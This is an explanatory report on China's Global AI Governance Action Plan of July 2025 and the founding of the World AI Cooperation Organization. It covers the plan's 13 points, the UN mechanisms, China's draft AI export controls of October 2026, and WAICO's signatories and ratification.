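# China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

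## What did China propose in Shanghai in July 2025?

On 26 July 2025, China presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the "Action Plan") and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Action Plan is a 13-point document about how countries should develop and regulate artificial intelligence together. WAICO is an international body that China wants to host in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

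AI governance means the laws, standards and agreements that governments and others use to try to steer AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes how governments had pursued it mostly through national and regional rules or in fairly exclusive forums such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Most developing countries have no seat of their own in any of the three. China addressed its proposals mainly to these countries, which diplomats usually call the Global South.

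### The opening of the conference

China made its proposals at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a government-sponsored event that is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. Shanghai first hosted it in 2018, and Premier Li Qiang, China's head of government, had already opened the 2024 conference, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). In 2025 more than 800 companies took part, including Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon as well as Huawei and Alibaba. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the speakers. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organizations attended the opening ceremony.

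Li's speech contained a warning and an offer, and newspapers differed in how much they reported of each. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and Engadget's *China calls for the creation of a global AI organization* also quoted a phrase about "technological monopolies". Li mentioned several bottlenecks, including a short supply of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent. Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) noted that Li named no country. The target was still fairly clear, since the United States restricts the export of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Dawn took the remarks as a reference to American policy.

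CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's English report, omits the monopoly warning and concentrates on China's offer. Li wanted AI to become an "international public good" that benefits all of humanity, and proposed wider access, joint innovation and common governance to achieve this. China would share its experience and products with other countries, especially in the Global South, take part in joint research and open up more of its open-source technology (software that anyone may use and modify). Li also spoke about risks, which according to China Daily included hallucinations (false statements that a model produces as if they were true), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI. Li said that governments' rules differed too much, and called for closer coordination and a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".

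Three days earlier, on 23 July, the Trump administration had published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Despite its similar title, the American document is a national programme with tasks for named federal agencies. Its international part, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, includes plans to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance", enforce chip export controls more strictly, and use diplomacy to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

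*China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) and other press reports present the two events together. The contrast suited Li, who could present China as the country that shares. But the dates are weak evidence that China was responding to the American plan. WAIC is held every year and had also opened in July in 2024, and much of what Li said had been Chinese policy for almost two years.

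### Two separate announcements

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), in the official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention WAICO in any of its 13 points, although the plan and the organization appeared on the same day. The text therefore gives no support for treating WAICO as the body that carries out the plan. The closest passages are general appeals for "various international platforms for scientific and technological cooperation" and for inclusive governance platforms. The only new institutions it names are two United Nations mechanisms.

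The plan and WAICO also have different origins. The conference issued the plan, and China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, thanked "all countries for their contributions to its adoption", although the published text does not list the countries that adopted it. The Chinese government alone proposed WAICO. *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) and Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* both treat the plan and the organization as separate items. A government can therefore support the plan without joining WAICO, and progress in founding the organization is not evidence that anyone has carried out the plan.

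At the same ceremony, China also launched an initiative on open-source AI, a disaster-warning system named MAZU, and a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). The center is the most likely to be confused with WAICO, because its stated tasks, capacity building and early work toward shared global rules, are nearly the same. But China presented the center as newly established, while WAICO was still a proposal that other states had yet to agree to.

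### The line from 2023

Ma traced both announcements to the Global AI Governance Initiative (the "2023 Initiative"), a statement of principles. President Xi Jinping announced it in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. China's UN ambassador then sent the text to the Secretary-General. The covering note is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

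Much of Li's speech repeats the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). There, China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, and the disruption of supply chains through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a standard Chinese term for sanctions and export controls. It also called for AI systems to be tested according to their level of risk and kept under human control, and for developing countries to have a greater voice.

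At the end of the 2023 text, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. The institution proposed in 2025, WAICO, would follow the purposes of the UN Charter and add to the UN's work, but China would prepare it with whichever states were willing, and its likely seat was a Chinese city. The purpose had also shifted somewhat, from governing AI to promoting cooperation on it, with governance as one task among several.

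Between the two dates, China worked on capacity building, the part of its programme that met the least resistance. This means helping countries with training, computing infrastructure, data and expertise so that they can build, use and regulate AI themselves. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus, and China published an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Ma cited both in Shanghai and wanted WAICO to carry them forward.

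### What the organization was to be

Li announced WAICO in the morning. That afternoon, Ma gave the most detailed explanation of it that the Chinese government gave in July 2025, and named three goals.

Under the heading of innovation, WAICO would become "a platform connecting supply with demand". It would lower barriers to what Ma called the transnational flow of production factors. In economics, this term normally covers capital and labour, and Chinese usage adds data and technology. Ma introduced this goal with an offer to share the opportunities of China's modernization. The aim is as much commercial as diplomatic, since China has AI products to supply and many countries of the Global South have few of their own.

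Under the goal of inclusive development, WAICO would help developing countries build capacity and an environment in which local AI innovation can grow, so that they benefit equally from the technology. Ma tied this to the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which sets targets in areas such as poverty, health and education.

Governance was the last and most ambitious of the three. China would use WAICO to connect countries' development strategies, regulations and technical standards and "gradually form a broadly agreed global AI governance framework". Technical standards let products from different makers work together, and regulators use them to decide whether a product is acceptable. A country whose companies already meet a standard therefore has an advantage when others adopt it. Ma immediately qualified the goal of a common framework by adding that countries' different policies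 and practices would be fully respected. These aims are in tension, because the more freedom members keep, the less a common framework can require of them. Ma did not say how WAICO would resolve this or mention any power to inspect AI systems, investigate accidents or enforce rules.

Membership was to be open. Ma welcomed "all countries who are sincere and willing" to the preparatory work and promised equality and respect for sovereignty, without any test of a country's political system or level of technology. According to Dawn, representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, attended the roundtable where he spoke, though attending did not commit them to anything. Ma said only that China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters, to use the city's head start in AI. The state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation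 of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) called the choice tentative and said the remaining arrangements were to be discussed with countries that wanted to join.

Those arrangements included nearly everything WAICO would need to function as an organization. China gave no founding date, budget or voting rule, and Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* noted that the details of the charter had not been disclosed. Xi presented the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally put it to a multilateral summit. Xi spoke of cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, a short version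 of Ma's governance goal.

### The place of the United Nations

Ma promised to "support the role of the U.N. as the main channel in AI governance" and to complement its efforts. A shorter account of the meeting from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), gives the UN "the core role". China repeated the point in the Action Plan, where it backed two UN mechanisms whose terms member states were still negotiating in New York.

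The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a month later, on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) establishes the panel as a group of 40 experts who publish a yearly assessment of the evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue as a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. It limits both to non-military AI. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Nearly 170 states attended the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

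Their remit overlaps with what China wanted from WAICO. The dialogue's topics include capacity gaps, the compatibility of different countries' governance approaches, and open-source AI. But the dialogue lasts at most two days a year and relies on the UN's existing staff and budget. A permanent organization could run training programmes or draft standards all year, so Ma's claim that WAICO would complement the UN is plausible for that work. The claim is harder to defend for the global framework, because states are also trying to agree on one at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the chairs of the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must seek common understandings on the priorities for international AI governance.

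### From a proposal to an organization

The 2026 agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization, meaning a body that states create by treaty and join as members. Such a body normally has its own staff, budget and decision-making rules, and can sign contracts and agreements in its own name. The International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency are examples. WAIC, by contrast, is a conference, and the Action Plan is a declaration without members.

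States have to negotiate a treaty to create an intergovernmental organization, so a premier's speech can only propose one. States usually accept a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature subject to ratification authenticates the text and expresses a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process, but the state has not yet consented to the treaty's obligations. The signatory must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to the obligations when it ratifies the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament and may take years or never happen.

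South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines entry into force as the moment when a treaty becomes legally binding. Treaties usually require a set number of ratifications first. If a treaty requires ten, and thirty states sign but only nine ratify, the organization it creates does not yet legally exist. States became what China calls "founding members" by signing, so a founding member may not have ratified the treaty.

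China's description of 2025 contains six aims against which the result can be checked:

- WAICO would match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and reduce barriers to cooperation across borders.
- It would help countries of the Global South to build, use and regulate AI themselves.
- It would bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together and, in time, produce a global framework with broad agreement.
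- Any willing state could join, on equal terms and with its sovereignty intact.
- The headquarters would be in Shanghai, if the other members agreed.
- The UN would remain the main channel of AI governance, and WAICO would add to its work.

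## What does the Action Plan ask for, and has any of it been done?

The Action Plan deals mostly with developing AI and spreading its use. Only one of its 13 points, the tenth, is mainly about safety. The official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs begins with six principles: doing good and serving humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The plan does not rank them, so a government can cite it whether it puts sovereignty or open cooperation first.

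### Development, infrastructure and data

Points 1, 2, 3 and 9 are about building and using AI. Point 1 is a general appeal to governments, companies, researchers and citizens to promote AI worldwide. Point 2 encourages "bold experimentation", closer coordination between regulators, and efforts to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also mentions "AI Plus", the name of a Chinese domestic programme for bringing AI into every industry. Point 3 lists places where AI should be useful, including factories, hospitals, schools and farms. Under point 9, governments should be "leaders and pacesetters" and give priority to reliable AI in public services such as health care and transport. They should also regularly assess the safety of these systems, the only recurring check in the plan.

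Points 4 to 6 concern what a country needs before it can develop AI. Point 4 covers clean power, networks, data centres and common standards for computing power, and includes help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Point 6 calls for the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data", a possible global platform for sharing it, and more diverse training data. The word "lawful" allows each country to keep its own restrictions on data exports.

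Point 5 of the Action Plan covers open source. It calls for developers in different countries to share code, technical documentation and other basic resources, so that fewer of them pay for work that others have already done. It also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities. But the Action Plan supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources", and it doesn't define what is sensitive. Each government can decide that for itself, as China did in October 2026 when it drafted new export controls.

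### Energy, standards and cooperation

Point 7 calls for joint standards on how much energy and water AI may use, and for low-power chips and more efficient algorithms. It also promotes using AI in climate policy and to protect biodiversity.

Point 8, on technical standards, relies on three existing bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It calls for national standards bodies to talk to each other more and for industry to help write standards faster. China already takes part in all three bodies, so this point requires no new institution.

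In point 11, the Action Plan calls the UN the "main channel" and supports its new scientific panel and dialogue on AI. Point 12, on capacity building, is the only one addressed to a particular group of states, the "leading countries in AI". The plan asks them to build infrastructure and laboratories with developing countries, train people, create datasets, and hold events that match suppliers of AI with buyers.

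Under Point 13, AI companies from different countries should exchange experience and cooperate on ethics and safety in specific fields, and think tanks and international forums should keep researchers, developers and regulators in contact. The point is titled "Building an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model", but it gives none of these groups a vote or a formal role in any decision.

### The safety provisions

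Point 10 calls for "timely risk assessment" and measures to prevent or respond to the risks found, with the aim of creating "a widely recognized safety governance framework". It then calls on countries to "explore categorized and tiered management approaches". This usually means sorting AI systems by use and level of risk and setting stricter rules for the riskier ones, as the European Union does in its AI Act. The plan doesn't list any tiers or give criteria for placing a system in one.

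Sorting systems by risk requires tests, and the Action Plan calls for "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI". It does not specify who would run the tests, whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen after a bad result. Point 12 adds "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's results. This could spare small states the cost of testing every model themselves, if they trust the country that did the testing.

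The plan also asks governments to share information about AI threats and develop emergency responses. Even governments that disagree about regulation could benefit, since a warning from one country can help others prepare for the same attack. This would require contact points, confidentiality rules and agreement on what counts as an incident, none of which are in the plan.

Countries should also "explore" traceability, which means having AI services keep records or mark their output so that investigators can find the source of harmful material. The stated aim is to prevent misuse, meaning harm by people who use AI. The rest of point 10 covers data security, personal information, secure development standards, and more research into making AI systems safer and easier to understand.

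The 13 points contain no capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must take extra precautions or stop. They set no binding limits on what anyone may build or deploy, and they give outsiders no way to verify that states and companies keep their promises. The phrase "loss of control", which in AI safety means that people can no longer correct or shut down a system, does not appear. The nearest wording is the principle of "safety and controllability". The 2023 Initiative was slightly more explicit, calling for AI to remain under human control.

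These omissions weaken the plan where an international agreement could add most. A country can introduce risk assessments on its own, but it has much less reason to limit its most capable systems alone, because its rivals could move ahead. However, strict limits would probably have lost China support among governments whose main complaint is that they have too little AI.

### Who issued the plan, and whom does it bind?

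The plan is not binding. States did not sign or ratify it, so a government that ignores it breaks no obligation. The introduction ends by "calling on all parties to take concrete and effective actions", and the points that follow use phrases such as "we need to", "we encourage" and "we support". The plan sets no deadlines, budget or duty to report, and it has no means of enforcement. It is also hard to tell whether a government has complied, because hardly any of the points contain a measurable target.

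Accounts differ on who issued the plan. The ministry says the conference and its high-level meeting "published" it, and Digital Watch uses the similarly neutral "presented". The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, treats it simply as China's plan in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). But *Toward a Shared Future* (Biegon, 2025), a report for Kenya's public broadcaster, calls the plan "adopted" and refers to "extensive international participation". *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), an opinion piece in China Daily, goes further, calling it "jointly initiated by China and global partners".

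None of these accounts names a partner or a state that formally endorsed the text, and Ma's thanks to "all countries" do not show whether any did. "Adopted" may still be accurate in a loose sense, since a conference can adopt a statement by general agreement, without a vote or signatures. But with no list of endorsing states, it is safest to treat the plan as a conference document that China led.

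### Progress at the United Nations

The plan has few targets, so the best available test is to compare its points with later events and ask whether the plan contributed to them. Point 11 has the clearest result, since the UN panel and dialogue were both active by July 2026.

China can claim to have supported this outcome, but the plan is very unlikely to have caused it, because UN member states had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which point 11 cites, to create both mechanisms.

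*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), the most detailed Chinese review of the plan's first year, gives China a larger role. It says that China "continued to promote" AI governance at the UN and that the General Assembly then moved from discussing principles to a regular agenda. Yao Xu has a stake in the result as secretary general of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which China launched at the same ceremony as the plan. The center issued the report for a forum at WAIC 2026. The report is useful as a catalogue of projects but is not an independent evaluation.

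### Training, open models and other projects

In July 2026 Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places over five years, which gives point 12 a number and a period that the plan itself lacks. An average of 1,000 places a year would be a large increase on China's earlier workshops. The third AI Capacity-Building Workshop, held in Shanghai in October 2025, had 38 participants from 21 countries, according to Yao. China would need about 26 workshops of that size every year to meet the pledge. The five years have barely begun, so the pledge is so far evidence of intent.

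Companies' training programs are larger. Huawei agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, four times as many as Xi's pledge covers. The comparison is rough because a short course in digital skills and a seminar for government officials serve different purposes. Neither figure shows whether participants can later build or regulate AI in their own countries.

The strongest evidence of wider access to AI comes from open models, which developers can download, adapt and run themselves. Alibaba had released more than 400 models in its Qwen series by February 2026, and Yao counts over a billion downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme switched from Meta's Llama to Qwen to build a model for Southeast Asian languages. A team in Uganda used Qwen to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages. This is close to what points 4 and 5 describe,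 since developers outside China adapted the technology to their own needs. But Alibaba began releasing Qwen models in 2023 for its own commercial reasons, and would probably have continued without the Action Plan.

The disaster-warning system MAZU is a better example of government action. By April 2026, China had deployed it in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and more than 40 countries were using it through the cloud. But China presented the system on the same day as the plan, so the two are parallel projects.

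Much of Yao's other evidence has a similar problem of cause and effect. The Chinese resolution on capacity building dates from 2024, and BRICS leaders issued their statement on AI governance in early July 2025, before the conference in Shanghai. The catalogue also includes self-driving trucks in a British port and a tool for drug safety reports at AstraZeneca China. Calling these ordinary business projects "international public goods" uses the term very loosely.

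There is less to report on safety. Ministers from China and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN agreed to promote an AI Safety Network, with planned work on model testing, early warning, deepfake detection and emergency response. This closely matches point 10, but agreeing to promote a network falls short of having a working one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that in September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI. This is probably the most important step toward the information sharing in point 10, and the two governments took it bilaterally.

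Yao lists many projects but concedes that the effectiveness of some "will need to be tested through continued operation". Yao also warns that cooperation should go beyond equipment purchases, access to platforms and short courses, because developing countries could otherwise become dependent on foreign technology in a new way. Several of Yao's own examples, such as cloud services from Huawei and Alibaba, carry this risk.

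### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require companies to get a licence to export the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

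The prohibited AI technologies include software that generates and alters malicious code autonomously, and large models trained on data that China classes as "core". The restricted category covers more of the ordinary market. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, lists three conditions, any one of which would bring a model's core technology under control: training with at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Chinese officials were thus willing to write capability thresholds into a national export rule 15 months after the conference published a global safety plan that had none.

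The commerce ministry responded to likely objections the same day, in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Its spokesperson called the revision routine, said it targeted no particular country, and noted that other major economies also have export controls. The spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The spokesperson also cited the risk of AI technology getting out of control, which the Action Plan does not mention in those terms.

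The ministry's answers and Rong's summary show how much depends on the way in which a model leaves China:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an app, a website or an API (an interface for other software) | No export control |
| Shares technology that is already public through open source or academic papers | No export control |
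| Releases restricted AI technology as open source for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |
| Exports the core technology of a model trained on "core data" | Prohibited |

Little would change for most users in the Global South, who could still use Chinese chatbots and download existing open models. Rong expects no real restriction on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed 2 trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold, but it would not qualify for the exemption because Baidu has kept it closed.

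The draft would matter more to a government that wants to run a closed Chinese model on its own servers, for example to keep health or tax records inside the country. That government would depend on a Chinese licence, while a Chinese company serving it from the company's own cloud could get automatic approval. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's promise of real access for the Global South, and with Yao's praise for models that partner countries run and control themselves.

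New open releases would also need state approval, even if it is normally immediate. Until the final rules take effect, companies already have to register certain transfers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state television, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas. The procedure was quick in these cases, but it gives officials a way to slow or stop a release if they change their minds. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

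The draft is hard to reconcile with point 2, where the appeal to "reduce and remove technology barriers" has no exceptions. China can defend the draft under point 5, which limits open exchange to "non-sensitive" technology. But the United States also justifies its chip controls by the sensitivity of the technology. If China used this defence, it could no longer object to such restrictions on principle, as the 2023 Initiative appeared to do, though it could still argue that its own controls are narrower.

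The ministry did offer WAICO members better terms. According to CCTV News, China would give "more convenience and support" to technology exports that members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. The spokesperson did not explain whether this meant faster licences or access to technology that other countries could not get. Either would give governments a practical reason to join WAICO. It would also make access to some Chinese technology depend partly on membership, whereas the Action Plan calls for lower barriers for everyone.

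## Has the organization been set up, and who has joined?

WAICO's 38 founding members have signed its founding agreement, and on 6 November 2026 China became the first state to ratify it. As of 9 November, China was still preparing the organization for operation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the ratification a sign of China's commitment to the preparatory process and said that China would keep working to make WAICO a functioning body, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

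### From Gyeongju to the signing ceremony

For almost a year after Li's speech, WAICO remained a Chinese proposal with no announced members. Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju on 1 November 2025. On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, held a press conference on a white paper about global governance. According to Fudan University, China said there that it was stepping up preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties. That day, CGTN still described Shanghai as the tentative choice for the headquarters.

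Some of the agreement's content became public when Kazakhstan's AI ministry posted the draft on a government portal for public comment until 15 July, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. Kazakhstan signed the day after comments closed, so they are very unlikely to have changed a text that 28 other governments were also about to sign.

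The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July, one day before WAIC opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No country had formally announced its membership before that day, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

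Xi announced WAICO's founding at the opening of WAIC on 17 July and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents the organization as already created. Two days later, a more careful Chinese-language report from Xinhua described the signing as an important stage in the process. It said the agreement laid the political and legal basis for WAICO's formal establishment, which was therefore still to come, and that China and the other founding members would try to get the organization running as soon as possible.

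Many governments that went to Shanghai that week did not sign. Thailand's prime minister, for example, spoke at WAIC, but Thailand was not among the 29 signatories. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). That figure combines countries with organizations, so it doesn't show exactly what share of the attending governments signed.

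### Later signatures and China's ratification

Eight more states signed at the end of July, all listed in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Dominica (not the Dominican Republic) signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six had their diplomats in China sign. China also counts these eight as founding members, and it has not said when it will stop granting that status.

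On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its yearly sessions, approved ratification. The decision, as published by Xinhua, is one sentence with no reservations or conditions. A state usually completes ratification by depositing a formal document with whoever keeps the original treaty. Neither the decision nor Guo's statement mentions this step, but China has good reason to take it because it initiated WAICO and hosts it.

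China ratified the treaty less than four months after signing it, but that is a poor guide to how fast other countries will move, because China proposed WAICO and would gain the most from it. In Brazil and South Africa, parliament normally has to approve a treaty of this kind, and the government may have more urgent business to put before it.

### What the founding agreement contains

According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, the agreement tasks WAICO with promoting international AI cooperation and global AI governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Orda.kz reports that the Kazakh draft limits members' cooperation to civilian purposes. If the signed text kept this limit, WAICO's remit excludes military AI, as do those of the UN panel and dialogue.

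The organization's functions are somewhat more concrete. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in post-Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards, making different AI products work together, and supporting open-source development. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, from India's World, gives a similar list and adds capacity building and coordination with the UN.

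The same Indian article reports that the agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat. This is plausible, since most intergovernmental organizations have a body where member states make decisions and a permanent staff that carries them out. But the article cites no clause of the agreement, and its editors prepared it with AI assistance. It also doesn't specify whether all members would sit on the Council or only some. If only some do, the rules for choosing them would matter a great deal to small states.

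According to Xinhua's report of 19 July, the agreement also has provisions on decision-making and membership. Xinhua, the Chinese foreign ministry, Reuters, RCC and India's World do not describe these provisions, and none of them gives the voting rule, the members' financial contributions, the procedure for admitting later applicants or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force.

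These provisions would show how much control China has. Xinhua lists "sovereign equality" and consultation among the members' principles, which suggests one vote for each state but leaves open whether decisions need unanimity. If they do, China could block any decision, but so could a small member such as Lesotho. If a majority is enough, the African members and a few allies could outvote China. Money could matter more than either rule, because a host that pays for most of the staff and programmes has influence over them however the votes are counted.

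The ratification threshold determines how soon WAICO can legally exist. If the threshold were five, willing governments could bring the agreement into force within months. If half of the 38 founding members had to ratify, China would need 18 others, which could take years.

Xinhua reports one assurance to hesitant governments, that joining WAICO would not affect a state's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but none of WAICO's reported functions involves limiting what members may build. The Action Plan has no binding limits either.

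### The founding members

The table lists the 37 founding members that can be identified by name.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
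| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Total | 29 | 8 |

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the ceremony names only some of the 29 signatories. The complete list comes from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, a study page by the Indian exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi. The source is not ideal, but other evidence supports its list. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026), an article in the financial magazine The Asset, names the same states except Pakistan, whose foreign minister is among the signers in the ministry's account. Reuters counted 10 African and 12 Asian signatories, which is also consistent with the list. Both lists use only "Congo", the UN's short name for the Republic of the Congo, so they probably do not mean the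 larger Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Qatar and Egypt as signatories, but neither is on the list. This is almost certainly a mistake, because adding them would bring the total to 31 and contradict both of Reuters' regional counts.

One founding member is still unidentified. Guo said on 9 November that there were 38 but did not name them, and the signatures China announced in July total 37. The 38th state may have signed at any time between the ceremony and Guo's briefing.

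### Who is outside

None of the 37 founding countries belongs to the European Union or the G7, which includes the United States and Japan. Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership. South Korea and Australia are also absent. China has no founding partner among the rich democracies, although South Korea and Germany sent representatives to the 2025 roundtable.

India is the largest developing country outside WAICO. It sent a delegation to WAIC led by an official of joint secretary rank, according to India's World, but did not sign. It is the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to stay out. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa all signed. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) notes that Indonesia and Ethiopia, which joined BRICS later, also signed. Iran, another newer member, signed two weeks after them.

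Signatories are most common in China's neighbourhood. All five Central Asian states except Turkmenistan signed. In Southeast Asia, seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed, up from five before Brunei and Vietnam did. Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand and Timor-Leste are not on the list. In the Gulf, only Oman and Iran signed. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are absent, which is significant because they have money to spend on AI infrastructure.

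Several states absent from WAICO belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and supply chain security that began in December 2025. Starr counts 24 members, including India, Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. Kazakhstan is the only one also among WAICO's 37.

The members also differ widely in technical capacity. Starr checked the first 29 signatories against the Global AI Index, in which the British company Tortoise Media ranks countries by investment, innovation and use of AI. China ranked second, and only three other signatories made the top 30: Malaysia at 24th, Brazil at 25th and Russia at 29th. China would therefore be by far the largest supplier of AI within WAICO, and most other members would mainly buy AI or receive training.

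### Is anything operating in Shanghai?

China's statements on the signing and the ratification do not name a secretary-general or specify a budget, office building or date for a first meeting. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed on 17 July that the first session be held in Astana, according to Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026). He also offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global. Neither source reports that the other members accepted.

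In the speech that announced WAICO's founding, Xi also announced programmes that are China's own and that the Chinese government can carry out without WAICO. He promised 5,000 training places, and centres for applying AI that China would set up with regional groups such as ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union. He also promised to extend the MAZU disaster-warning system to 30 countries. These programmes may later become part of WAICO's work, but they are not evidence that it has begun any.

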